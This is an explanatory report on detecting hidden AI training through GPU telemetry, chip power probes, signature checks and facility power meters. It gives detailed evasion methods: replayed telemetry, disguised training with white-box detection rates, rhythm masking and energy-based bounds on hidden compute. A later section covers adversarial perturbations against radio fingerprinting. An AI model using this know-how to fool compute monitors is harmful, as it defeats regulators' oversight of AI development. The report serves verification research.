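The dataset contains 930 ordinary recordings, each five seconds long. They cover 25 programs unrelated to AI and 17 openly available language models with 4 to 21 billion weights, with each model recorded during inference and three kinds of training. The software calculated 30 features from each recording, most of which describe how the signal divides between slow and fast fluctuations.

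The classifier was fitted on some of the 17 models and tested on the rest. It sorted 97 per cent of recordings correctly into training, inference and non-AI work. Labelling every recording as training would have been right 55 per cent of the time. The optimiser update was the most recognisable part of training, because it is quieter than the other phases and has a distinctive mix of frequencies.

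The method may not need such a fast probe. Nearly all of the signal's power was at frequencies below 20 kHz, and the classifier was still about 95 per cent accurate with 1/256 of the readings.

The headline figure is based on a limited set of inference recordings, which contained only forward passes over whole blocks of text. This made the test harder in one way, because each model's training and inference recordings differed only in the task. But the classifier had no examples of token-by-token generation, which a data centre that serves customers spends much of its time doing. It is also uncertain how well a classifier fitted on one H200 works elsewhere, and two published versions of the classifier gave conflicting answers when Kimpson applied them to later recordings.

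### Who controls the reading

Gargiulo and Kulp warn that an operator can fake or replay telemetry, because it reaches the verifier through software on the host computer. Even a perfect classifier cannot detect that the readings were replayed from an earlier inference run.

How serious this is depends on the operator. According to Rahman and Tajdari, a customer that rents GPUs from a cloud company controls only its own programs, so the cloud company can collect the telemetry itself and has good reason to trust it. A company or state that owns the chips controls all of the software. In that case, they say, the verifier needs a tamper-resistant way to read the counters, cryptographic signatures that prevent anyone from substituting or replaying readings, and proof that the monitoring program is the original.

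Current GPUs do not provide this protection. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) write that safeguards built into AI hardware might have to withstand attackers with state resources. *Adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors*, Manifund's funding proposal for a follow-up to the telemetry study, accepts that an operator could spoof the telemetry and plans to measure heat, sound, magnetism and current from outside the chip.

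An outside probe avoids this problem, but the verifier needs physical access, a way to stop the operator tampering with the probe, and probably a continuous presence on site. A data centre with 10,000 GPUs would need 10,000 probes if each measured a single chip. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, expect that agreements will rarely allow such close access, so they try to detect training from the power draw of a whole facility.

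An outside sensor can also pick up activity that GPU telemetry misses. Rahman and Tajdari attached a smart plug to one desktop computer and compared its readings with the GPU's own. The two agreed fairly well on ordinary work, with a correlation of 0.9. The rest of the computer drew about 68 to 80 watts during ordinary AI and scientific work, but 180 to 230 watts during some kinds of disguised training, and the GPU's telemetry did not show this extra power.

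Operators may object to a fast probe because they want to keep their work secret. Telemetry read once a second gives no direct access to a model's weights or training data. But *Open telemetry as a first metrological layer*, an online essay that proposes shared monitoring of public computing clusters, notes that physical measurements can reveal more, and that researchers have reconstructed model architectures from electromagnetic leakage. The thinned-out recordings suggest that a much slower probe could be nearly as accurate. Operators might accept such a probe more readily, though it is unclear how much it would still reveal.

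### Training in disguise

Even if the readings are genuine, the operator can change the work so that training looks like something else. Both studies tested this by creating disguised training. They fitted the classifier to ordinary work and all but one of the disguises, then tested it on the one left out, to imitate an operator using a new disguise.

Rahman and Tajdari developed 20 families of disguise over five rounds, alternately improving the disguises and the classifier. A classifier fitted only to ordinary work missed every run in one family and most runs in several others. Once it had examples of each family, it caught all of them. In held-out tests, average detection was 95.2 per cent for the 18 families designed without access to the classifier's inner workings. The other two were white-box disguises, whose designers could inspect the previous round's classifier, and detection fell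 to 87 per cent for one and 43 per cent for the other. The average across all 20 families was 92.2 per cent. For the four families tested on several GPUs at once, detection was at least 99.6 per cent, which is encouraging for the verifier because the largest training runs need many chips.

Gargiulo and Kulp made 680 recordings of four disguises. The table shows the share detected when the classifier had no examples of disguise, and when it had examples of the other three disguises. The detection figures are 95 per cent confidence intervals, and the loss of speed is given as a range over four models.

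| Disguise | Detected, fitted to ordinary work | Detected, fitted to the other disguises too | Loss of training speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100% | 100% | 28–56% |
| Second | 74–92% | 100% | 39–42% |
| Third | 80–100% | 99–100% | 48–56% |
| Fourth | 30–74% | 48–88% | 34–69% |
| Fourth, with an added rule | 90–100% | 98–100% | 34–69% |

The results for the second and third disguises are good evidence that training the classifier on examples of some disguises helps against others. The classifier must have learned something that the disguises have in common.

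The result for the fourth disguise is harder to interpret. If all 17 models had been equally hard to detect, 170 recordings would have given an interval of roughly 61 to 75 per cent. The actual interval is almost three times as wide, so the misses were probably concentrated in certain models. Repeated recordings may therefore help a verifier less than they would if each one were an independent test. Ten independent five-second recordings, each with a 48 per cent chance of revealing the training, would reveal it 99.9 per cent of the time. But the classifier may miss the training of some models in nearly every recording, and an operator would prefer to train those models.

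The added rule checks recordings that the forest has labelled as inference for the trace of a single optimiser update. The researchers set its threshold so that it never relabelled an ordinary calibration recording of inference or non-AI work as training. It did cause some false alarms on ordinary recordings that weren't used for calibration.

The test behind the figure of at least 98 per cent was also less of a surprise than it looks. The forest had no examples of the fourth disguise, but the people who wrote the rule knew how that disguise had got past the forest. The telemetry study has a similar weakness, because Rahman and Tajdari added features in response to particular disguises and then used some of those features in the held-out tests. A stricter test would be to freeze the classifier and then have a separate team try to defeat it.

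The averages can also mislead, because an operator would use its best disguise, not a typical one. Among the 20 families in the telemetry study, held-out detection fell below 90 per cent for five and below 50 per cent for one. As a crude illustration, if each new disguise had the same one-in-twenty chance of pushing detection below half, an operator who tried ten would have a 40 per cent chance of finding at least one that did. Evading detection doesn't always require knowledge of the classifier's workings, either. Detection was only 59 per cent for one family from the first round, whose designers had no such knowledge.

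To choose its best disguise, the operator needs a classifier to test it on. Rahman and Tajdari treat the white-box case, where the operator has full access to the regulator's classifier, as "a disaster scenario for governance", like an operator infiltrating the regulator and stealing the classifier. *Whitebox evasion is the baseline*, a reply published online, argues that it should be the normal assumption. States that distrust each other would each want to inspect the classifier before accepting its verdicts, so the agreement would give every party a copy. This view is more convincing for treaties. A domestic regulator might keep its classifier secret, but would then depend on nobody ever leaking it. The reply suggests publishing the method and keeping only the measurement schedule secret, so that an operator wouldn't know when it was being watched.

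On this view, 43 per cent is closer to the relevant figure than 95 per cent, and the probe's advantage is less certain. Gargiulo and Kulp compare their 48 to 88 per cent with the telemetry study's 43 per cent and suggest that a faster sensor makes disguise harder. That may be true, but the telemetry study's disguises were designed with knowledge of the classifier and Gargiulo and Kulp's were not. A better-informed opponent might lower the probe's figures further.

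Disguising a training run also slows it down. In the earlier example, a forbidden run took 10,000 chips 29 days. A 28 per cent loss of speed would stretch it to 40 days, and a 69 per cent loss to about 94. Rahman and Tajdari think such slowdowns would make disguise uneconomic for the largest models. *Whitebox evasion is the baseline* argues that this deters only operators motivated by money, and that others can afford to pay and wait. A state that badly wanted a forbidden model might well accept a two-month delay.

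## Checking power draw against declared work, and metering a whole data centre

If a classifier only looks for training, the operator can disguise training as anything else, and Scher and Thiergart expect that a state could tolerate the resulting loss of speed. They propose a signature check instead, in which an inspector gets temporary access to the operator's code, confirms that the chips are doing permitted work, and records their power draw. After that, the inspector needs only the power readings and investigates if they differ from the recording. To evade this check, the operator has to make hidden training look like one of its declared jobs, which is harder than making it look like anything other than training.

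The recording also comes from the operator's own chips and software, so it doesn't have to generalise from other machines. Baker and colleagues propose a compromise in which the verifier records permitted work on its own similar hardware, but those recordings have to generalise to the operator's chips.

Engineers had already identified programs running on supercomputers from their power draw, in studies where nobody was trying to hide anything. Kimpson found no earlier experiment that tested a signature check using sensors outside the chip, and ran one on a single H200.

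### Testing the signature check on one chip

The operator in this test declares three kinds of work: reading prompts with a small language model, generating tokens with it, and sitting idle. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current in 62 runs. The runs covered the permitted work, ordinary training, work unrelated to AI, and five kinds of disguised training, including training that alternated with inference and training that ran at the same time as inference on the same chip.

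An isolation forest scores each five-second window by how easily random cuts separate it from the rest. Suppose the permitted windows had a single feature, with values 10, 11, 12, 13 and 20. A cut at a random point between 10 and 20 has a 70 per cent chance of leaving the 20 on its own, while isolating the 12 takes at least two cuts, one on each side. A new window with a value of 21 always falls on the same side as the 20, so it usually reaches the end of its branch after one cut and gets a high score for being unlike the permitted work. The real forest has 500 trees and uses all 25 features.

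When the check had a complete recording of the permitted work, it flagged every window of training that ran beside inference, and at least 99.9 per cent of the windows in each of the other disguises. Kimpson then ran it as a continuous monitor on a separate day's recordings, which contained 188 episodes of training hidden in declared inference, lasting from five seconds to four minutes. The monitor detected all 188, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds between the first training step and the alarm. Kimpson counted 47 episodes as detected because an alarm was already on when they began, presumably from the previous episode.

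The monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for most of that time. It spent less than half an hour generating tokens, and the test day included no prompt reading. The monitor raised no alarms during token generation, but a test that short can't rule out a true rate of up to 6.3 alarms an hour. Even at one alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, inspectors monitoring 10,000 chips would receive more than 1,100 alarms an hour. They could perhaps ignore alarms unless many chips raised them together, as should happen in a large training run, but Kimpson's experiment used only one chip, so it couldn't test this.

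The margin between permitted and hidden work was also thin. The threshold was 0.629, and the least conspicuous hidden run never scored below 0.658. When Kimpson resampled the short recordings used to set the threshold, the threshold was as high as 0.641.

The disguises were not adapted to the check, and they did not include the type that most reduced detection in both earlier classifier studies. The 99.9 per cent figure is therefore not comparable with those classifiers' much lower detection rates for their hardest disguises.

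An alarm means that the chip did something its operator had not declared, but not necessarily training. During undeclared work unrelated to AI, the monitor was in alarm 99.8 per cent of the time, and its scores for that work were in the same range as its scores for training. It also flagged a run that went through every step of training and then discarded the results. Kimpson compares the alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which inspectors must investigate but which is not in itself a violation. The operator may have made a mistake or had a good reason to change its plans.

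### Why the recording must be complete and supervised

The check depends on its recording of permitted work, which Kimpson calls the reference. If the inspectors forget to record a declared job, this fault is easy to notice because the monitor raises an alarm whenever the chip does that job. When Kimpson left idle time out of the reference, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 per cent of the idle time on the test day. When the reference lacked prompt reading, the check flagged every window of it, compared with 1 window in 170 when the reference included it.

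Other faults give the verifier no warning, because permitted work still causes no alarms. The reference determines what the software treats as normal and how unusual a window must be to cause an alarm. If the operator trains during the recording, the software may accept training as normal, or the threshold may be too high to catch it. An honest mistake in assembling the reference can have the same effect. One monitor with such a mistake missed all 188 hidden episodes and raised no alarms on permitted work.

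An operator with something to hide therefore has a strong motive to interfere with the recording, and a good opportunity, because the recording takes place on its own chips. Inspectors have to be certain that no training is going on during it. Kimpson's references came from honest runs, so the experiment does not show how inspectors would make certain of this. Scher and Thiergart rely on access to the code, but they accept that inspectors may find it hard to be confident that the code they see is what is running. Inspectors would also have to return whenever the operator made major changes to its work. Because code is so sensitive, Scher and Thiergart suggest using a neutral party, or inspectors who live on site and have limited contact with their home country. Similarly, in arms control, inspectors can compare a nuclear warhead with a template, but someone first has to show that the template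 came from a genuine warhead.

The recording should also cover several days. A reference that Kimpson made from about four minutes of token generation flagged 11 per cent of the rest of the same run and 29 per cent of token generation on other days. The full reference, made from several sessions, flagged 0.6 per cent on the test day.

A monitor that raises no alarms may be broken, which the verifier can test by running some real training. The monitor that missed all 188 episodes also flagged only 0.17 per cent of ordinary training, so one such test would have exposed the fault. But ordinary training is easy to detect because it is quite different from permitted work, and another faulty monitor passed this test while missing a less conspicuous hidden run. The test cases therefore have to resemble permitted work as closely as well-disguised training would. This means the verifier needs examples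 of disguised training to test the check, even though the check itself can run without them.

A real operator would also have much more to declare. Kimpson's reference covers one small model, while a company may serve many models under changing demand. Kimpson did not test how much larger the reference would have to be for a workload like that, or how much more effort it would take to record. A longer list of permitted work would probably make hidden training harder to detect, because more of the permitted work could resemble it.

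### How earlier classifiers did on the same recordings

Kimpson rebuilt two versions of the classifier from *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, using the published data and method, and tested them on the new recordings. One version was trained only on ordinary work, and the other was also trained on examples of disguised training.

| Kimpson's recordings | Flagged as training by the version without disguises | Flagged as training by the version with disguises |
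|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 100% | 100% |
| Permitted token generation | 0% | 0% |
| Permitted prompt reading | 2.4% | 100% |
| Two runs of training beside inference | 100% | 100% |
| A third run of training beside inference | 0% | 100% |

A verifier could not have known in advance which version to trust. The first misses one hidden run completely, while the second catches it but would wrongly flag every chip that was reading prompts in a data centre that serves customers. This is possibly because some of the disguises contain a lot of real inference, so a classifier that has learned to label them as training may also label honest inference that way. The originals might have done better, since Kimpson's equipment was different and the rebuilt version without disguises was only 91 per cent accurate on its own data, compared with the published 97 per cent.

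Learning from examples of training can still work. Kimpson also fitted a classifier of the same type to recordings from the monitored chip, including the permitted work. It did nearly as well as the signature check and detected all 188 hidden episodes, though it raised three false alarms during token generation. Another classifier, fitted to different workloads on the same chip, caught only 0.6 per cent of the hardest hidden run and flagged all prompt reading as training. Good recordings of the declared work seem to matter more than the choice between a classifier and a signature check.

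### Following the rhythm of training from a single meter

Kimpson and colleagues designed a detector for a whole facility that needs only one meter on the power supply. The meter would take about ten readings a second, a millionth of the rate of the fastest chip probe.

The check looks for the square wave described earlier, in which power draw dips about once a second while the chips exchange results. Scher and Thiergart note that training Llama 3.1, Meta's large language model, caused sudden power swings of tens of megawatts.

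The swings are so large because the chips' power draw rises and falls together. If 10,000 chips each vary by 100 watts in step, the total varies by a megawatt, whereas independent variations would mostly cancel, leaving a total variation of about 10 kilowatts. The rhythm may therefore be easier to detect from outside a building than on a single chip. On one A100 (an older Nvidia chip) training alone, with no other chips to wait for, the rhythm changed the power draw by only a few watts out of about 370.

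The rhythm is not perfectly steady. Every step has to wait for the slowest chip, so an overheating chip or a congested network link can slow the whole run for seconds to hours. In simulations, a test for one fixed frequency detected 98 per cent of steady runs but only 23 per cent of runs whose rhythm typically wandered by 0.4 cycles a second.

Kimpson and colleagues' detector tracks the rhythm as its frequency changes, using a method from sonar and gravitational-wave searches. It divides five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds. In each frame, it measures how far each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second stands out from the typical level. It then finds the path through the frames with the highest total, after subtracting one unit for every step up or down in frequency, and divides that total by the number of frames.

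Suppose each of three frames has one frequency that stands out by 3 units. In a training run, that frequency might move by one step and then stay put, so the best path scores (3 + 3 + 3 − 1) / 3, or about 2.7. During inference, the three frequencies are unrelated, say at least six steps apart. The penalty for jumping to another exceeds the 3 units gained, so the best path stays at one frequency and scores 3 / 3, or 1.

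Kimpson and colleagues set the threshold so that 1 per cent of simulated five-minute windows without a large training run caused a false alarm. The detector caught at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs, even when the rhythm varied widely. The meter can be simple, provided it takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second. Detection fell to 32 per cent when each reading was averaged over a full second, because that smooths out a once-a-second rhythm.

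All of these results come from simulated power data. The model of training is based on published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues had to devise their own model of inference and have not checked it against a real data centre. If real inference has rhythms that the model lacks, false alarms will be more common. In most of the tests, the training run took nine-tenths of the simulated workload's peak power, which makes it easier to detect than a smaller run among a lot of inference would be.

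### What a day of observation adds

Kimpson and colleagues tried eight ways of disguising the rhythm, each at several strengths. In 43 of the 46 tests, the detector caught at least 95 per cent of five-minute windows, but the most effective disguise they found hid 73 per cent of the windows.

A large training run lasts for weeks, so the operator has to hide it for thousands of windows. If each window gave an independent 27 per cent chance of detection, a run would have only about a 2 per cent chance of going undetected for the first hour. But windows from the same run are similar, and some runs are hard to detect in nearly all of them.

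To combine the windows, the verifier keeps a running score that starts at 1. For each window, it estimates *p*, the share of honest windows that look at least as much like training, and multiplies the score by 1/(2√*p*). A window in the top 1 per cent multiplies the score by at least 5, while one in the middle of the honest range multiplies it by about 0.7. The verifier raises an alarm when the score reaches 1,000. For an honest data centre, the multiplier averages 1. If the windows are also independent, the expected score stays at 1, and the chance that the score ever reaches 1,000 is at most one in a thousand, however long the verifier watches.

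This test caught 44 per cent of the runs with the strongest disguise within an hour, and 87 per cent within a day. Watching for longer would help little, because the scores of nearly all the remaining runs did not tend to grow. An operator that knew what made those runs hard to detect would train the same way, so its chance of escaping detection could be much higher than 13 per cent.

That disguise makes training less efficient. In an experiment with a very small model, it took 93 per cent more computation to reach the same result. At that rate, the 29-day run in the earlier example would take 56 days. The increase could be different for a much larger model.

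Energy storage that smooths a data centre's power draw could also hide the rhythm, and an operator might install it just to protect the grid. The verifier would then have to meter the power between the storage and the chips, or meter the storage itself, which would charge and discharge in the same rhythm.

### Other loads with the same rhythm

The detector recognises a repeating schedule, which other kinds of work can also have. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five other loads, including an ordinary program that repeats a similar cycle, inference requests that arrive at regular intervals, and a chip's own power-management system. They tried three classifiers that used several features of the power trace, and each labelled all five loads as training at least 97 per cent of the time. Better software cannot solve this problem, because loads that draw power in the same way produce the same readings.

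Some honest data centres could therefore cause repeated false alarms, for instance if they process large batches of text at regular intervals. The verifier could keep a list of harmless frequencies for each site, as gravitational-wave researchers do for their instruments, but training at a listed frequency might go unnoticed. The method also works poorly at sites that are allowed to do some training, because the permitted training would set off the detector.

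### How much hidden computing a power meter can rule out

The signature check and the rhythm detector test whether chips are doing the wrong kind of work. Compute accounting also depends on how much work they do, and Baker and colleagues propose to estimate a data centre's total computing partly from power meters. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much extra computing could escape a check based on power alone.

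Energy is a poor measure of computing because some operations use more of it than others. On an A100, energy use ranged from 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation. Most of the difference came from the number format (how many bits the chip uses for each number). Even with 16-bit numbers throughout, energy use varied by a factor of two, mainly because some values take more energy to multiply than others. The operator controls all of this, and the meter measures only the total, so a few energy-intensive operations can give the same reading as many efficient ones.

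Suppose the operator declares 16-bit work that takes up 42 per cent of an A100's capacity of 3.12 × 10^14 operations a second. Each operation could use between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, so the power for the declared work could vary by 143 watts. The chip's overhead could vary by another 41 watts. If the energy per operation and the overhead are both at the bottom of their ranges, the operator can use 184 watts for other work without exceeding what the chip might draw doing only the declared work. At 0.51 picojoules each, a cautious estimate for the operations that use the least energy on the chip, 184 watts is enough for 3.6 × 10^14 hidden operations a second, or 1.16 times the chip's 16-bit capacity.

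The figure can exceed 1 because the operations that use the least energy work on 8-bit numbers, which the chip can process twice as fast. These operations just fit into the remaining 58 per cent of the chip's time. This is the worst case, because less declared work would leave less energy to divert, and more would leave less time on the chip.

The true limit may be lower than 1.16, because there may be no program that reaches all of these extremes at once. The operations that used the least energy were also multiplications by zero, which do no useful work. Even so, Kimpson and colleagues made pairs of runs with the same declared work and the same total energy, and in one pair the dishonest run also did hidden work equal to 0.41 of the declared capacity. A more accurate meter would not help, because the calculation of the 1.16 limit already assumes a perfect one.

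Other information does help. Each row in the table adds a condition to those above it. The last column applies the single-chip figures to 10,000 A100s as a rough illustration, although Kimpson and colleagues have not extended their bound to a whole data centre.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Largest possible hidden computing, as a share of declared capacity | Time to hide 10^25 operations |
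|---|---|---|
| The number format of the declared work | 1.16 | 32 days |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from re-running it at the same clock speed | 0.34 | 109 days |
| Hidden operations cost at least as much as those measured in part of a real language model | 0.071 | 17 months |
| The chip is in use throughout, so its overhead is never as low as that of a cold chip | 0.059 | 21 months |

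Power readings would be a serious obstacle to a secret training run at 0.059, but no verifier can meet all the conditions today. The reduction to 0.34 depends on the verifier's chips using almost the same energy per operation as the operator's. The energy use of four A100s agreed to within 2 to 3 per cent, but other types of hardware may differ more. The reduction to 0.071 relies on measurements of only two configurations of one part of a language model, and other useful work could use less energy.

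The most immediate obstacle is determining the chip's clock speed. A chip needs a higher voltage to run faster, and each operation then uses more energy. If the verifier doesn't know the clock speed, re-running the declared work barely improves the bound, which stays at about 1. Verifiers currently have no deployable way to check the speed without trusting the operator. Kimpson and colleagues suggest that an antenna beside the rack might detect it, because circuits emit radio waves at their switching frequency, but they have not yet tested this.

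## How one added signal misleads classifiers that identify radio transmitters

Besides measuring a chip's clock speed, engineers can use an antenna to tell apart radio transmitters of the same make and model, because no two distort a signal in quite the same way. In recent systems a neural network identifies the transmitter, and an attacker can mislead it by adding a signal much weaker than the transmitter's own. This attack leaves the transmitter unchanged, whereas the disguises tried on AI chips changed the work the chips were doing.

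Radio identification is meant mainly for cheap wireless devices such as remote sensors. *Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification for Narrowband Systems, Modelling and Classification* (Zhang, Woods and colleagues, 2021) explains that cryptographic keys are hard to manage across large numbers of such devices, and that an impostor can easily copy a device's network address. Flaws in the waveform are present in every message and require no extra parts in the transmitter.

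### The flaws that identify a transmitter

These flaws are called hardware impairments. They arise in the analogue parts of the radio, where an oscillator generates a carrier wave, a mixer puts the data onto it, and an amplifier strengthens the signal.

The oscillator never runs at exactly its nominal frequency. In LoRa, a long-range, low-power radio standard for sensors, an error of ten parts per million shifts an 868.1 MHz carrier by about 8,700 cycles a second. A receiver can easily measure this offset, but it is a poor fingerprint because it changes with temperature. Zhang and colleagues measured the offsets of five LoRa devices on six days over three months and found that they drifted even within an hour. They then applied the measured offsets to simulated packets (short bursts of data) and trained a neural network to identify the devices from packets with one August day's offsets. The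 network was correct for 90 per cent of packets with offsets from another August day, but for only 60 and 55 per cent with offsets from two days in September. By then, one device's offset had drifted to another's earlier value. Zhang and colleagues recommend correcting the offset before the signal reaches the network.

The mixer works with two copies of the carrier, a quarter of a cycle apart. These are the in-phase (I) and quadrature (Q) components, and each carries part of the data. I/Q imbalance is any difference in their strength or any error in their spacing. An imbalance of one decibel multiplies the I component by about 1.06 and the Q component by about 0.94, so a transmitter sends the pair (1, 1) as (1.06, 0.94). A receiver that checks only whether each number is positive still gets the right data, but an identification program can use the small displacement to recognize the transmitter.

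Real amplifiers multiply strong signals by a smaller factor than weak ones, whereas an ideal amplifier would multiply every signal by the same factor. In a standard model with the default settings that Zhang and colleagues used, raising the input fivefold, from 0.1 to 0.5, raises the output only about fourfold, from 0.21 to 0.84. The exact relationship between input and output varies from one amplifier to the next.

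Several flaws together identify a device much better than one. In simulations with 50 transmitters, using both the mixer's strength errors and its spacing errors was about three times as accurate as using either alone. With amplifier differences as well, Zhang and colleagues' network identified up to 99 per cent of packets from 50 simulated transmitters, and 89 per cent from 200.

The receiver's own oscillator and mixer add flaws to whatever it records, so the recorded fingerprint reflects both the transmitter and the receiver. This makes it harder for anyone, including an attacker, to train a classifier with one receiver and use it with another.

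### From a radio packet to a label

*Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of universal perturbations against a classifier that identifies radio transmitters. The classifier had to identify which of ten LoRa transmitters had sent a packet.

Every LoRa packet begins with a preamble of eight identical chirps, which are tones that sweep steadily through a range of frequencies. All transmitters send the same preamble, so differences between recordings of it come from the hardware and the surroundings. The receiver samples the signal a million times a second. Software then finds the start of the packet, scales the signal to a standard strength, corrects the oscillator offset and extracts the preamble.

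The software next turns the preamble into a spectrogram, a grid of numbers showing how strong each frequency is at each moment. Ma and colleagues used a version designed to cancel much of the distortion a signal picks up on its way through a room. A neural network takes the grid as input and returns the label of one of the ten transmitters.

The researchers tried three types of network. A convolutional neural network (CNN) detects small patterns anywhere in the grid, as it would in a photograph. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) processes the grid in time order and keeps a running memory of what came earlier. A gated recurrent unit network (GRU) is a simpler version of the LSTM. They trained each network on 36,000 packets per transmitter, recorded over four days, and all three were more than 92 per cent accurate on packets from other days.

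A network can reach such accuracy without relying on hardware flaws alone. In *An Adversarial-Driven Experimental Study on Deep Learning for RF Fingerprinting* (2025), a CNN learned to recognise four transmitters from raw signals, with a training accuracy of 99.95 per cent. When tested at a different time and place, it mistook 98.7 per cent of one transmitter's signals for another's. An attacker that recorded the transmitters' signals and replayed them through its own equipment, which had different flaws, passed for one of the four 96 per cent of the time. The researchers concluded that the network had mixed up the hardware with the surroundings and with patterns in the signals. This was a small laboratory test, and preparation like Ma and colleagues' is intended to reduce the problem, but the result suggests that an attacker may not have to imitate the hardware.

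### One change that works on most inputs

To define a universal adversarial perturbation precisely, let *x* be an input to the classifier, written as a list of numbers, and let *k*(*x*) be the label that the classifier gives it. A universal perturbation is a single list of numbers *v* that meets two conditions:

- ‖*v*‖ ≤ ε
- *k*(*x* + *v*) ≠ *k*(*x*) for at least a share 1 − δ of the inputs *x*

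The norm ‖*v*‖ measures the size of *v*, and the limit ε keeps it small. One common norm is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers in *v*, and limiting it limits the perturbation's power. The symbol δ is the largest share of inputs that may keep their labels. If δ is 0.2, for example, *v* has to change the labels of at least 80 per cent of inputs.

In the earlier example with two timings, the classifier's score was the second timing minus the first, and a score above 4 meant chip A. If *v* adds 4 to the first timing and subtracts 4 from the second, a reading of 11 and 19 from chip A becomes 15 and 15. Its score falls from 8 to 0, and its label changes to B. Because *v* lowers every score by 8, it changes the label of any reading labeled A that scores 12 or less, but never the label of a reading already labeled B.

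With such a simple rule, one change will obviously work on many inputs. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) found that a neural network's boundaries between labels run in related directions around different inputs, even though its rule is far more complicated. They calculated a single faint pattern for each of six image-recognition networks and added it to 50,000 photographs not used in the calculation. The pattern changed between 78 and 94 per cent of the labels, depending on the network.

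One such pattern had a norm of 2,000, against about 50,000 for a typical photograph, which gave it roughly 0.16 per cent of the photograph's power. It changed 85 per cent of labels, while random patterns of the same size changed only 10 per cent.

To explain the gap, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found the shortest route from each of many photographs to the nearest boundary. A relatively small set of directions accounted for most of these routes, and even a random mixture of the 100 most important directions changed 38 per cent of labels. If the routes had pointed in unrelated directions, a universal pattern would have needed to be about as large as a random one to have the same effect, at least ten times larger than the pattern they found.

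The patterns also worked on networks they weren't designed for. A pattern calculated for a network called VGG-19 changed more than half of the labels assigned by each of the other five networks. An attacker might therefore be able to calculate a working pattern without the victim's network.

Sadeghi and Larsson applied the idea to radio in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification* (2018). Their classifier identified a signal's modulation, which is the way it carries data, and not the device that sent it. They also introduced the perturbation-to-signal ratio, which Ma and colleagues later used. In decibels, the ratio is 10 log₁₀(*P*ᵥ/*P*ₓ), where *P*ᵥ is the perturbation's power and *P*ₓ is the signal's power. At −10 dB, the perturbation has a tenth of the signal's power, at −20 dB a hundredth and at −30 dB a thousandth.

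At −10 dB, Sadeghi and Larsson's universal perturbation halved the classifier's accuracy, a far larger drop than random noise of the same power caused. A perturbation prepared on a very different network worked about as well as one prepared on the target classifier itself, and being out of sync with the signal hardly weakened the attack. Sadeghi and Larsson suspected that other neural networks used on radio signals would have the same weakness.

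Researchers then began to attack networks that identify devices. But Ma and colleagues point out that several early studies assumed full knowledge of the victim's system, or used signals from cables or simulations. In one simulation, the classifier was only 61 per cent accurate before the attack.

### Attacking a classifier that the attacker has never seen

Ma and colleagues distinguish the attacks by what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has both the victim's network and its training data. A grey-box attacker has only one of the two. A black-box attacker has neither, so it must train a stand-in classifier, called a surrogate model, on its own data.

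A surrogate is useful because two networks trained on the same task with similar data tend to have similar decision boundaries. If a fixed change pushes most of the surrogate's inputs over a boundary, it will often push the victim's inputs over one too. The attacker can find this change in advance without sending the victim a test signal.

An attacker can instead calculate a new perturbation for every packet, which is more effective if they know everything. Ma and colleagues tried two standard methods of this kind in the white-box setting. Against the CNN, the simpler method caused errors on up to 87.2 per cent of packets and the more thorough one on up to 96.2 per cent. With a perturbation at −30 dB, the thorough method reduced the CNN's accuracy from 97.6 to 5.2 per cent, while random noise of equal power hardly changed it. The altered spectrogram looked the same as the original.

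A universal perturbation has to work on every packet, so it needs more power to mislead a classifier as often as a perturbation made for one packet. At −40 dB, methods that calculated a separate perturbation for each packet misled the LSTM and the GRU nearly every time. The universal perturbation, also prepared with full knowledge of the classifier, misled the LSTM about 80 per cent of the time and the GRU about 60 per cent. But a universal perturbation is more practical because an attacker can prepare it in advance. An attacker would have to record a packet before calculating a perturbation specific to it, and the LoRa preamble in these tests lasts only about eight milliseconds.

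In the first black-box tests, the universal perturbation caused errors on 88.2 per cent of the LSTM's packets at −30 dB. The attacker's setup closely resembled the victim's, however. The attacker's training packets were new recordings, but they came from the same ten transmitters that the victim was trained to recognise. The surrogate was also an LSTM, and differed from the victim in having a smaller layer.

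### Does the type of network matter?

Ma and colleagues next generated a perturbation from each of six networks, a larger and a smaller version of each type, and tested it on all six. The table shows the share of packets that the victim network mislabelled.

| Surrogate used to prepare the perturbation | Against the CNNs | Against the LSTMs | Against the GRUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, same version as the victim | 89.9–90% | – | – |
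| CNN, other cases | 52.3–57.4% | 80.2–86.1% | 64.6–74.5% |
| LSTM | 49.4–78.5% | 90% | 87.2–90.1% |
| GRU | 72.9–87.1% | 90–90.1% | 90% |

The attack was least effective with the smaller LSTM as the surrogate and the smaller CNN as the victim, but it still caused errors on almost half the packets. An operator of such a system could not rely on protecting it by keeping the type of network secret.

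Ma and colleagues attribute the differences in the table to how similar the networks are. That explanation fits the LSTMs and GRUs, which are closely related and very vulnerable to each other's perturbations, but not the CNNs. The two CNNs differ by only two layers, yet a perturbation from one misled the other just over half the time, while a perturbation from the smaller GRU misled both about 87 per cent of the time. An attacker who correctly guessed that the victim was a CNN and trained a slightly different one would therefore have done worse than an attacker who guessed wrongly and trained the smaller GRU. Neither would know how well the perturbation was working without seeing the victim's labels.

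The CNNs also seem to have been harder to mislead in general. For a later test, Ma and colleagues chose perturbations of −16 to −14 dB for the CNN and −39 to −37 dB for the LSTM, so the CNN's were about 200 times as powerful.

### Changing the day, the devices and the timing

An attacker would not have to keep updating the perturbation, because it still works months later. Ma and colleagues prepared one from packets recorded in August 2022 and tested it on packets from the same transmitters recorded between 28 December and 6 January. In August, the −16 dB perturbation had misled the CNN 83.8 per cent of the time. Four months later, its success rate varied from day to day but stayed around that level, and the other two networks gave similar results.

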